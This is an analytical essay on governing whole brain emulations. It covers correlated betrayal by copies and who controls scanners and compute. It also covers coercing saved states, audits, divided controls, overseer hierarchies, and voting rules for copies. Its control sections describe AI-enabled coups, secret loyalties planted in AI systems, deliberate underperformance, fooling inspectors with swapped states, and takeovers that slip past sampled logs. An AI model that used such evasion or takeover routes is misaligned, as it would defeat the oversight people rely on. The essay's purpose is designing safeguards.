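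Jack and Oskar separated as babies, however, and copies would separate as adults, whose personalities are more settled. Someone who is more conscientious than most of her colleagues at 40 usually still is at 50, but people do change. Suppose that people's scores on some trait correlate at 0.7 with their own scores ten years later. If many templates each had two copies, and the copies changed independently, the scores of the two copies after ten years would correlate at

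0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49,

which is about the same as for identical twins. The 0.7 is only an assumption, and the copies would still remember the same life before the scan. But at 1,000 times human speed, they would reach this point in less than four days.

### One traitor or ten thousand

Suppose that a government employs 10,000 copies of one guard, and that each has a 0.1% chance of betraying it during her service. If the chances are independent, the chance that nobody betrays it is

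0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%.

If each of the 10,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance of betraying the government, at least one betrayal is nearly certain, and the government should expect about ten. If the chances are perfectly linked, there is a 99.9% chance that every copy stays loyal and a 0.1% chance that all of them betray it. The table also includes a case in which half of each copy's risk comes from a shared cause that would turn every copy at once, and the other half comes from her own experiences.

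| How the chances are linked | At least one copy betrays | Three guards on the same door all betray | All 10,000 betray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.995% | 1 in a billion | practically never |
| Half the risk shared | 99.3% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Perfectly linked | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Three guards protect a door far better than one if their chances of betrayal are independent. If they share even half of the risk, a joint betrayal becomes 500,000 times more likely, and the two extra guards add little protection.

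Armies already know how to deal with ten scattered traitors, because the other 9,990 soldiers can arrest them, but nobody in the force could stop all 10,000 if they turned together. The government should usually worry more about the 0.1% chance of a general betrayal than about the near certainty of a few separate ones. The exception is a post where one traitor could do unlimited harm, for instance by stealing the saved states and giving them to a rival.

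Real copies would fall between the extremes. In *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior*, Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues had Swedish twins play a game for real money. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. They estimated that genetic differences explained more than 40% of the variation in how people responded to offers. Identical twins could still differ considerably in their decisions, but fresh copies of one adult would share much more than genes.

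Copies could also persuade each other to become disloyal. A guard who had lost faith in the government would know which argument had changed her mind, and could expect it to work on her other copies.

Resets would make betrayal rarer by erasing grievances before they could grow. But they would also keep the copies alike, so any betrayal would be more likely to involve all of them. If the government instead let its guards live long, separate lives, more of them would probably turn against it, but at different times and for different reasons, so the others would have a better chance of stopping them.

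The tendency of copies to act alike could sometimes protect the public. If a ruler ordered 10,000 copies of a decent guard to fire on a crowd, they might all refuse. However, while rulers with human armies have had to give such an order to find out whether soldiers would obey, this ruler could stage the scene for a single copy first. If she refused, he could look for someone else to copy who would obey.

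## Who would control the scanners and computers?

A ruler could choose an obedient person to emulate only if he had the equipment to do it. Making an emulation would take a preserved brain, many microscopes, software to trace the neurons and a very large computer. In 2026 different organisations hold these things, and nobody has enough of all four. Anyone who controlled one of them, and could refuse it to others, would have some influence over whose mind was emulated and whom the emulation worked for.

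### From a brain to a saved state

Preservation is the cheapest step, and small cryonics organisations already offer it, though nobody knows whether their methods keep enough detail. One company would struggle to monopolise the service. But each brain is unique and scanning destroys it, so only one party can ever scan it. Whoever holds a preserved brain therefore decides who can emulate that person, and the donor can no longer object.

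Imaging would cost far more, and the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Maximilian Schons, writing in Asimov Press, extrapolates from the mouse that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, also estimates $100 billion with electron microscopes, but about $4 billion with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel until cheaper light microscopes can see the connections. The memo's writer made these rough estimates with an AI model's help. At the Foresight Institute's workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome claimed that a complete scan would take a year and cost less than $100 million.

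McIntyre's figure looks very low compared with the memo's list of equipment. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, but manufacturers now make only a few hundred such research instruments a year. The scan would also need between 1,000 and 2,000 people to process 1.2 million blocks of tissue.

Nobody owns such a fleet. Harvard, the Janelia research campus, Google and the non-profit E11 Bio are among the groups developing the methods, and the US National Institutes of Health is funding a scan of about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They expect that even a whole mouse brain will need a large central facility rather than scattered university laboratories, which could limit how many groups can take part.

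The first organisation to build a human-scale facility would have a lasting advantage. Schons expects later scans to cost less mainly because the owner will already have bought the microscopes. That owner could scan a second person for much less than a rival would spend on its first, and could turn away any candidate it disliked.

Next, software has to trace the neurons through the images. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about eightyfold, according to Schons, but the job would still take nearly two million people a year. Whoever wrote software good enough to replace the proofreaders could keep it secret.

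The same is true of the rules by which neurons change as a person learns, which no scan of a dead brain would reveal. According to the LessWrong memo, measuring them might cost from $100 million to $10 billion. The field might have to pay this only once, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in these rules. But secrets leak, and researchers like to publish (Google has already released PATHFINDER), so this kind of advantage would probably not last as long as the advantage of owning the microscopes.

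The end product would be a file, which the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 roadmap estimated at 8,000 terabytes for a fairly simple model of one human brain. Storing it would cost $160,000 a month at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte, very little for something that cost billions to make. It would also be easy to steal. A thief with a connection of 100 gigabits a second could copy it in a little over a week, and one with access to the building could carry it away on about 270 large disks.

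### What one computer could run

How many emulations a controller could run depends on how much biological detail each one needs. The table gives the roadmap's estimates of the computing requirements for emulating one human brain in real time, and the number of emulations a computer doing 10²¹ operations a second could run if processing were the only limit.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | What a 10²¹ computer could run |
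|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 1,000,000 emulations in real time |
| Each neuron's firing | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 1,000 emulations in real time |
| Electrical activity in each part of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | One emulation at a tenth of human speed |
| Cell chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | One emulation at 1/10,000 of human speed |

If modeling when each neuron fires is enough, the owner of this computer would have a staff of a thousand emulated people. If an emulation needs detailed electrical activity, she would have a single adviser who took ten years to do a year's work. If it also needs the chemistry, the adviser would do less than an hour of thinking in a year. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which details matter, so nobody can yet say how much power a given computer would give its owner.

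A computer this powerful would also be enormous. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies use. According to the LessWrong memo, brain models can't use the circuits that make the chip so fast at AI, which leaves about 67 trillion operations a second. Reaching 10²¹ would therefore take about 15 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI rates chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which suits AI better than brain models. Still, a computer that could run a thousand of these fairly simple emulations would use most of the world's AI chips.

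Memory would be an even tighter limit. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 15 million of them could hold only 150 emulations of 8,000 terabytes each. The memo assumes that engineers would find ways to shrink the file and skip unnecessary calculations, and estimates that each emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, with a range from 10,000 to 40,000. Renting 20,000 for one emulated worker would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year.

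The closest anyone has come to emulating a human brain was in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 chips to simulate 86 billion very simple neurons, with wiring they had partly guessed from an MRI scan. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so about five minutes of brain time took about ten hours to compute.

According to the memo, present hardware would also limit emulations to about five times human speed. The computer would simulate the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every chip would have to finish its share of a step and exchange results before the next step began. At five times human speed, each step would have to take no more than 20 microseconds. At ten times, the limit would be 10 microseconds, but the calculation alone would take about 11. Adding more chips of the same kind wouldn't make 1,000 times human speed possible, because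 each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, much less than a message needs to cross the network and return.

Early emulations might therefore be much easier to supervise than those in the 1,000-times examples. An emulation running at five times human speed would experience 15 months between a board's quarterly meetings, compared with 250 years at 1,000 times human speed.

### Who owns the computers?

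Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that would be enough to run 250 emulated people at human speed if Google used its chips for nothing else.

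Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. An emulation project might well rent its computers too. The cloud company could then raise its prices, cut off the power or, if the project lacked good encryption and secure hardware, copy the saved states. Selectors who investigated the project's directors would also need to investigate the cloud company and any government that could give it orders.

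Computers may not remain the scarcest resource. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap, the processing power a dollar buys had been growing tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. If growth continued at roughly that rate, the price of running an emulation would fall a thousandfold in 11 to 19 years, from $40,000 an hour to $40. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, and by then many companies could afford to run one. Few could afford the scan, so whoever owned the microscopes and the saved states would hold the power. A stolen file would also be much more dangerous, because the thief could run it almost anywhere.

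If emulations came sooner, chips would be the bottleneck, and a few American companies and the governments that regulate them would decide who ran emulations.

### From computers to political power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would depend on far fewer people who might refuse to help. The report describes three dangers: leaders could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, replace human staff with AI loyal only to themselves, or build secret loyalties into AI that everyone else trusted.

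Exclusive access to the first emulations would matter less than exclusive access to the AI systems in the report, which could far surpass people at planning, persuasion and hacking. An emulation would start with human abilities. A few hundred emulations, even of a brilliant hacker, would be an extremely expensive workforce and a small one by a government's standards. According to a calculation in the LessWrong memo, the chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so a plotter who had good AI would probably use that. Exclusive access to emulations becomes dangerous if they arrive before comparable AI, or if they become so cheap that one organisation can run a million experts while its opponents have none.

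The point about replacing human staff applies better to emulations, because they could fill the posts in which people now refuse orders. Developers can train an AI to obey, but nobody knows how to edit a scanned brain to make it obedient, so the controller would have to find people who were already loyal and copy them. One reliable follower would be enough, however, because he could fill every post with copies of her.

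Secret loyalties would be easier to create in emulations than in AIs, and possibly harder to find. Planting one in an AI requires tampering with its training, which may leave traces in the data or the company's records. An emulation could already have one from her life before the scan. If a minister had secretly promised the template a fortune or threatened her children, all her copies would remember it. Comparing them with the original scan would reveal no tampering, because the scan would contain the same memory. AI systems that design their successors might pass on a hidden loyalty, and emulations who helped choose the next templates could do something similar by recommending their friends.

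A controller could also let inspectors examine one saved state of an emulated woman and then run another, such as one saved a year later, after he had spent that year winning her over. The inspectors' report would accurately describe the state they examined, but a different one would be doing the job.

### What a controller could do to an emulation

A trustworthy template gives no protection if somebody else chooses which saved state runs. Imagine a controller who wants a decent emulation to approve an illegal order. She refuses. He restarts her from the same saved state and tries a different story, in which the order is a drill, the victims are terrorists, or a court has already approved it. He tries her when she is exhausted, and again just after he has shown her a faked message from her daughter. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, independent of the rest, the chance that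 she agrees at least once in 500 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Running all 500 copies for an hour each, at $40,000 an hour, would cost $20 million. The copy who agreed would not remember the others' refusals. To outsiders, it would look as though a woman known for her integrity had considered the order and approved it.

The calculation fails if her refusal doesn't depend on the story or her mood. Some people might refuse in all 500 attempts, and a project would do well to look for them. But the controller would decide which facts they saw, so even they could be mistaken about things they had no way to check.

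He could also threaten her. Deletion might not frighten someone who had accepted it before the scan, but he could threaten to hurt another copy of her, or to keep one running alone for a century. A person who regards her copies as herself would be especially vulnerable to this. Prisoners can hope that a tyrant will die or that someone outside will notice they have gone, but an emulation's friends might not know that this copy of her existed.

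Forced work would be less reliable. The controller could see whether a frightened scientist had written a report, but he might not be able to tell whether it contained her best ideas. She could do mediocre work for years while appearing to try hard. He could check by giving several copies of her the same problem, but if they all resented him, they might all hold back.

A thief would have the same powers as a lawful owner, and the emulation might not know she had been stolen. If the thief started her in a copy of her usual office, she could go on working for what she believed was the same project. Even if the people responsible for her deleted every copy they held, the thief's copy would remain captive. A project that promised its template good treatment could therefore keep that promise only while its security held.

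Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic models that combine data from many brains, not copies of a particular person. If so, no individual's past conduct would show whether the emulations could be trusted, and the controller would be the only person whose character could be investigated.

### Would emulations be slaves?

In 2016 Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson disagreed about whether this kind of treatment would be normal. Hanson imagined a society of emulations that runs largely on wages and contracts. Caplan predicted that "a large majority of ems are likely to be effectively slaves", which Hanson found incredible.

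Caplan argues that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either. People would at first control which brains were copied and what conditions the copies woke up in, so they could choose docile people to copy. He thinks the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that an owner can't tell how much they are capable of. Copying would remove that obstacle, because an owner could give a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel, see what they achieved, and then threaten all the others with terrible pain if they did worse. He expects this to last, because treating emulations better would cost more as their numbers grew, and docile workers would be unlikely to rebel.

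Caplan doesn't think emulations would be conscious, so he considers this an excellent outcome for the humans, who would be rich and safe. One reader objected that Caplan's argument relies on emulations responding to threats of pain, which is a reason to think they could suffer.

Another reader, Peter McCluskey, doubted that the owners could supervise their slaves. An owner who checked on a fast emulation once a day would see her only once every three or four years of her time, about as often as a shipowner heard from sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. He argued that slavery has not usually worked well under such conditions. Emulated managers running even faster might work for millennia between checks. They would probably sympathise with the emulations under them, and a company that controlled them tightly would lose to one that gave them more freedom.

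McCluskey's objection depends on how fast the emulations run. If they ran at five times human speed, an owner who checked daily would see each emulation once every five days of the emulation's time, which is close enough supervision for almost any employer. Caplan's prediction is therefore most plausible for the first emulations, who would be slow, few and entirely dependent on one company's machines. Whether they later became free might depend on whether they got faster before their owners built a reliable way to control them.

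Caplan's argument is weaker on testing. An owner can use copies to measure how quickly a worker solves a problem he already understands, but not how well she could do at something nobody has done before, such as designing safety measures for a new kind of AI. Supporters of emulation want that kind of work done most. The owner would need her goodwill for it, and might get more from her by offering rights and a share of the computers.

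### One holder or many?

One argument for giving emulation technology to a single organisation, or regulating it heavily, is that this could reduce the risk of accidents. Emulations who altered copies of their own brains to become more intelligent might accidentally change their values. The risk would be smaller if each improved generation had plenty of time to study the method before anyone used it again. Emulations could also stop once they were somewhat more intelligent than people, and work on safe AI by other means. But either kind of caution works only if everyone who can make such changes agrees to it. If twenty organisations held the technology, the least patient would determine how fast they all moved. A monopoly could also choose to emulate cautious people, whose emulations would fall behind if organisations were competing.

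The opposing argument starts from the risk that the wrong people would control the technology. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a 2019 workshop at which the neuroscientist Randal Koene worried that a lone bad actor who got emulated could end up with total power. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, asked whether a small group of wise overseers would be safer than the public. He pointed out that the corporate and military leaders in charge of AI just happened to get there, and that nobody chose them for their wisdom. He preferred democratic control. Wiley doubted that this would be safe either, since majorities can persecute minorities and crowds can turn into mobs.

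A simple calculation with invented figures shows where the two sides disagree. In this example, each holder has a 2% chance of causing a disastrous accident and, separately, a 20% chance of wanting to use emulations to seize power.

| Number of holders | At least one causes an accident | All want to seize power | At least one wants to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.8% | 49% |
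| 10 | 18% | about 1 in 10 million | 89% |
| 30 | 45% | practically never | 99.9% |

If honest holders can stop a dishonest one, a takeover happens only when all of them are dishonest. Three holders would then be safer than one, with a total risk of about 7% instead of 22%, but thirty would be riskier than either because of accidents. If the first to attack wins whatever the others do, one dishonest holder is enough for a takeover, and a monopoly would be safest even with a 20% chance of tyranny. The calculation leaves out racing between holders, which could make each of them more reckless as their number grew.

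If emulations were slow and expensive, honest rivals would probably have time to notice an attempt to seize power and respond. That is a reason to have several groups control the scanners and computers at first, and given who owns computers now, several would be more likely than one or thirty. Very fast emulations would change this, because even a month's lead could give the leader decades of subjective time.

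A monopoly would also be hard to keep. Even if the monopolist refused to scan anyone else, a thief who stole one saved state would have a person to copy. That thief would probably have little respect for the law. Wide access would give thieves more places to steal from, but each theft would change less.

The emulations themselves would have reasons both for and against wanting many holders. If there were only one, a badly treated emulation could not leave for a better employer, and nobody outside would have a comparable emulation who could describe normal treatment. If there were thirty, she might be able to move, but it would be more likely that one of them was a sadist who had a copy of her.

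Heavy regulation could in principle let several groups control the technology while forbidding the riskiest experiments. But the regulator would have to know what every large computer was running and be able to shut any of them down. That would give it much of the power that people feared a monopolist would have, and somebody would have to stop it from abusing that power.

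## Which institutions could hold emulated people and their controllers in check?

Governments already use elections, audits and shared keys to restrain people whose character they can't be sure of. Some of these methods could work on emulations, though most depend on the checkers thinking about as fast as the people they check.

### What checks do to mayors

Brazil has produced some of the best evidence that checks change behaviour. Its mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can run for re-election. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week to check how federal money had been spent. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the reports on 476 towns. Under first-term mayors, 5.5% of the audited money had gone on rigged contracts, inflated bills or theft,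 compared with 7.4% under second-term mayors. After allowing for other differences between the towns and mayors, they estimated that mayors who could be re-elected misused 27% less.

Second-term mayors might differ from first-term mayors in other ways, since voters had already chosen them twice, and this could make the comparison misleading. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared them with first-term mayors who later won re-election, and compared towns where the sitting mayor had barely won in 2000 with towns where the mayor had barely lost. The gap remained in both comparisons. They couldn't entirely rule out that mayors learn to steal with practice, but first-term mayors with as much political experience also stole less.

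The gap was small in towns that had local media or a public prosecutor. In towns without local media, the prospect of re-election cut the stolen share by 9 percentage points. It did not seem to reduce violations that voters would struggle to notice, such as spending health money on teachers' salaries.

Audits themselves also reduce corruption. By early 2015 the lottery had picked 1,949 towns, some of them more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared towns facing their first audit with towns that had been audited before, and found about 8% less corruption in those audited before. An audit raised the chance of later legal action by 20%, and in the researchers' model, mayors' fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the improvement.

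In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption, but the effect faded in later rounds. In an Indonesian experiment, 24% of the money that villages reported spending on a building project was missing, and telling villages that an audit was certain cut the missing share by only 8 percentage points.

These results suggest that an emulation project could get the same people to behave better by giving them something to lose. But the checks did not prevent most of the theft, and they relied on courts and police that no mayor could overpower.

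### Dividing the controls

A project could split what a controller needs among separate organisations. One would hold the saved states in encrypted form, and another would own the computers. A third would hold whatever the emulations needed to act on the outside world, such as bank accounts, laboratory equipment and passwords to government systems. A controller who wanted to restart a decent emulation 500 times, until one copy approved an illegal order, would have to request her saved state from another organisation each time, and its staff would probably ask why.

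This protection would disappear if the computers' owner could keep the first copy. A computer has to decrypt an emulation to run her, and a dishonest owner could save a copy of her then. So the body that held the saved states would need to inspect and seal the hardware before releasing anyone to it. The three bodies would also have to answer to different people, because a government that could give orders to all three would itself be the controller.

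Dividing the official computers would not prevent abuse on an unofficial one. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that society would have to govern what happens on any hardware able to run digital minds, including privately owned machines, because an owner could imprison or torture somebody inside one without anyone noticing. To limit the intrusion, they suggest a digital inspector who sees everything on a machine, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards her memories of the visit. If the inspector's code were public, the owner could check that she would report nothing else, but somebody would still have to find the machine before she could inspect it.

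Within each body, a two-person rule could stop one corrupt official from acting alone. The US military uses such a rule for nuclear weapons. If 1% of officials would help to misuse an emulation, the chance that two particular officials would both do so, assuming they are independent, is

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.

In practice the body would need enough officials to cover holidays and night shifts. If any two of twenty could approve a request, a plotter would need only to find two willing people among the twenty. The chance that at least two exist is

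1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%,

which is worse than relying on one named official. Drawing the pair by lottery for each request would bring the risk back to 1 in 10,000, provided that the plotter couldn't keep asking until the right pair came up. The rule would also fail if the second official got used to signing without reading, or if the two officials were copies of one person, who would tend to fail together.

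### Nineteen years between reviews

Suppose that a board of ordinary people reviews an emulation's work every week. At 1,000 times human speed, she lives through

7 days × 1,000 = 7,000 days ≈ 19 years

between one meeting and the next. To see her once in each of her own weeks, the board would have to meet every ten minutes. The table shows the problem at lower speeds. Its last column assumes that the reviewer works the same hours as she does and takes as long to check a piece of work as she took to do it.

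| Speed of the emulation | Her time between weekly reviews | Share of her work one reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 week | 100% |
| 5 times | 5 weeks | 20% |
| 100 times | 2 years | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 19 years | 0.1% |

The simplest answer is to limit how fast emulations run. At five times human speed, which may be about the most that present hardware would allow, an emulation reviewed weekly would experience five weeks between reviews, which is closer supervision than most executives get. At 1,000 times human speed, she would have about nineteen years between reviews in which to work on a secret plan. But a speed limit would not limit the total amount of work to check. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to her speed, so the money that pays for one emulation at 1,000 times human speed would also pay for a thousand at human speed,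 and the board would have to supervise them all.

A speed limit would also give up much of the reason for building emulations, and a rival that ignored it would get ahead. A project could instead let emulations think quickly but delay their actions. The body that controlled the bank accounts and laboratories could hold every request for a week. This would work for a payment or an experiment, but less well for advice, since an official can't undo the effect of reading a persuasive memo.

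Without some limit, fast emulations could make life very unstable for everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property continued at their historical rate in digital time, nobody could expect to live through them all. For example, if a human society had one upheaval every 50 years, a society of emulations running 1,000 times faster would have one every 18 days, or about 1,600 in an 80-year human life.

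Open logs of everything an emulation did would let the reviewers look back over the nineteen years, but they would have time to read only a small sample. Random sampling works well against repeated offences. If reviewers read a random 0.1% of the log, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 separate thefts, but only a 0.1% chance of finding a single act such as copying a saved state to an outside computer. Brazil's auditors could rely on sampling because mayors steal repeatedly, but sampling is poorly suited to catching a coup, which happens only once.

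Publication helps more when somebody spreads the news. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) found that publishing the audits before an election cut mayors' chances of re-election by about 20%, and that the effect was stronger in towns with a radio station. Emulations' logs would be longer than any audit report and much harder to understand, and some would contain research too dangerous to publish.

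### Who oversees the overseers?

Emulated overseers could keep up with emulated workers. Suppose human officials supervise emulations running at 10 times human speed, who supervise others at 100 times, who supervise the workers at 1,000 times. If each overseer reviews the level below once a week by her own clock, no emulation goes more than ten subjective weeks without a review.

The officials would then depend on two layers of emulations to tell them what the workers were doing. If each layer had an independent 5% chance of missing or hiding a serious problem, the officials would learn of it about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The middle layers would also gain power, because they would decide what the officials heard. Officials could reduce this power by skipping the layers at random, slowing a worker to human speed and questioning her themselves, much as Brazil's lottery sends federal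 auditors straight to a town.

Someone would also need the authority to stop an emulation quickly. A human official who took one minute to decide would give a worker running at 1,000 times human speed almost 17 hours to finish what she was doing. The emulated overseers could instead pause her first and ask the officials afterwards. A mistaken pause would do the worker little harm if she soon resumed, but an overseer could also use this power against anyone who opposed her. It would be safer if each pause lapsed unless the officials confirmed it within, say, a day.

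### Terms that end in a pause

A project could also give each emulation a fixed term, counted in subjective years, and pause her when the term ended. It would store her saved state and promise to restart her later in a comfortable life without authority. She would then have less reason to cling to power than a dictator who expects to be killed once he gives it up.

Fixed terms can weaken the incentive to behave well as the end approaches. In the Brazilian figures, second-term mayors, few of whom ever returned to office, stole more than first-term mayors. An emulation in her last month in office might likewise decide that she had nothing left to lose. To prevent this, the project could pause her when her term ended and delay her reward, restarting her on good terms only if auditors found nothing serious. She would notice no time passing while paused, so the audit could take ten years. Bostrom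 and Shulman similarly suggest that early AI systems could have their states stored and be compensated once the most dangerous period was over.

She would have to trust people she might never have met to keep that promise, perhaps decades later. If she didn't trust them, the end of her term would look like death to her. The pause would also achieve little if her successor was another copy of her, or if she controlled the computer that was supposed to pause her.

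Bostrom and Shulman also suggest letting an earlier saved state of a digital mind approve or veto later changes to that mind after seeing their effects. A project could extend this to changes caused by holding power. If an emulated woman had been in office for twenty subjective years, the project could restart her earlier self, saved when she took office, show her what she had done since, and ask whether she should be allowed to continue. The earlier self might recognise excuses that a stranger would miss. However, she would see only the records that somebody chose to show her, and if she had hidden bad intentions from the start, she might be pleased by what she saw.

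### Guards from rival lineages

Shulman designed a more elaborate check for two countries that don't trust each other, each with a government run by copies of one person. They want a treaty against a dangerous technology, but neither will let the other's inspectors in, because inspectors can also spy.

His solution is for them to inspect in joint teams, each with a copy from every lineage that signed the treaty. The team runs inside a program that has public code and protects the emulations from tampering. Every member sees what the others see, and each has an independent way to warn the outside world. Apart from these warnings, the team can send only short, public messages, so that it is hard to hide a code in them. At regular intervals the members return to their saved states and forget any secrets they have learned. Each country has to trust only its own member, because that member can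 raise the alarm alone.

Shulman imagines such teams watching and testing every citizen for treaty violations, and thinks the same methods could eventually join many lineages into a single world order. A smaller team could guard the saved states or the computers inside one project. Five guards from five lineages would be much harder to corrupt than five copies of one guard.

The five lineages might still share a motive, since all of them could gain by taking resources from biological people, who would have no member on the team. Adding a sixth lineage would hardly help. A lineage could also raise false alarms to provoke an attack on a rival, so somebody would have to check the evidence before anyone acted on an alarm.

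The program that protects the team is another weak point. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a related device they call a *treaty bot*, an AI that two rivals build to enforce an agreement. If the rivals build it together, the more skilled side may hide a flaw that the other can't find. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side inspect it, but this works only if the less skilled side can build something good enough. A small country negotiating with a rich company's emulations might not be able to.

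All of these checks would be hard on the emulations. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company confines her, watches her constantly, deceives her about whether she has escaped, and erases her memory even when she behaves well, in case she is forming a plan. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this plausibly wrongs her, and argue that developers should delay creating such minds until they have resolved these problems. A project that didn't wait would have to either mistreat its emulations or use fewer safeguards, and any emulations it mistreated would have more reason to resist.

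### One person, a million votes

One wrong Bradley and Saad describe is that Emma has no say in the rules she lives under. She can't vote, own property or sign contracts. The obvious remedy is to give emulations the same rights as everyone else, but those rights were designed for a world where nobody could create a million adults overnight.

If the price of running an emulation fell to $40 an hour, someone with enough computers could buy a million votes for about $40 million, because each copy would need to exist only long enough to vote. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call such copies "voting-clones". They note that even without any plot, equal votes would give digital minds control once they greatly outnumbered biological people, including control over taxes, benefits and property law. In their later paper, they conclude that society will have to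 either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the mass production of minds.

The table compares some possible rules in a town with 1,000 biological voters and one lineage of 2,000 copies that run at ten times human speed.

| Rule | The lineage's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 67% |
| No more than 100 copies | 9% |
| One vote per lineage | 0.1% |
| Votes in proportion to subjective time | 95% |

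*Capping copies.* Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a government could issue permits to reproduce, or require anyone who creates a copy to set aside enough money to support it. These rules would also protect the welfare system, which could otherwise go bankrupt paying a basic income to every new copy. But the government would have to decide how to treat illegal copies. Giving them full rights would encourage people to make more, while giving them none would create a class of slaves. Shulman and Bostrom think that such copies might keep their moral status but lose some of their political power.

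*Sharing one vote.* Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that anyone who creates copies could be required to divide her own vote among them. A woman with 99 copies would then have a hundredth of a vote, as would each copy. This would remove the incentive to make copies for their votes. The rule seems fair on the day of copying, but much less so after fifty subjective years, when each copy may have her own friends, work and opinions. Parents don't have to share their votes with their grown children. An emulation such as Emma, whom the company built from thousands of brains, would also have no single lineage whose vote she could share.

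*Weighting votes.* In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion of democracy among emulations, one participant asked whether somebody running at ten times human speed should get ten votes, since a four-year government would last forty years for her. Another replied that this would roughly mean more power for the rich, who could afford more speed. Others suggested making new copies wait before they could vote, as children do. The law would need to set a minimum wait in both calendar and subjective time. If it counted only subjective time, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would get through eighteen years in less than a week. If it counted only calendar time, an organiser could run the copies at a thousandth of human speed while they waited, which would cost about a thousandth as much if Hanson is right.

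Having all copies of a person share one vote seems the safest rule for the first few elections, because it would remove the incentive to copy people for their votes without banning any copies. A government could give long-lived copies a larger share of a vote as they grew apart, but copies who wanted extra votes would then have a reason to fake disagreements.

No formula would help if a controller decided how the copies voted. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that giving corporations the vote would in effect give extra votes to the people who run them, and emulations who depended on a controller for their computers would raise the same problem. A secret ballot would offer little protection, because the controller could copy a voter just before the election, ask the copy how she intended to vote, and then decide whether to let the original vote.

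Shulman and Bostrom propose testing whether such rules are fair by asking whether people would accept them for biological humans who could copy themselves. They think humans with that ability would probably change their constitutions too. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that might one day qualify as persons. Such systems could split, merge, return to an earlier copy and survive indefinitely, and they argue that these systems should count as persons without simply receiving the rights designed for humans. Emulations would have these abilities too, although their minds would be human.

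Some rights could be safer than the vote to grant early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Public support may be limited. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median guesses were that half of citizens would want digital minds to have basic protection from harm and 30% would want them to have civil rights beyond that.

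### Who enforces the rules?

In 2026 the leading AI companies mostly set and enforced their own safety rules. In February, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) describes as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The September promises are too recent to judge. The February change suggests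 that a company may loosen its own rules when following them could make it lose its lead, which is when an emulation project would need them most.

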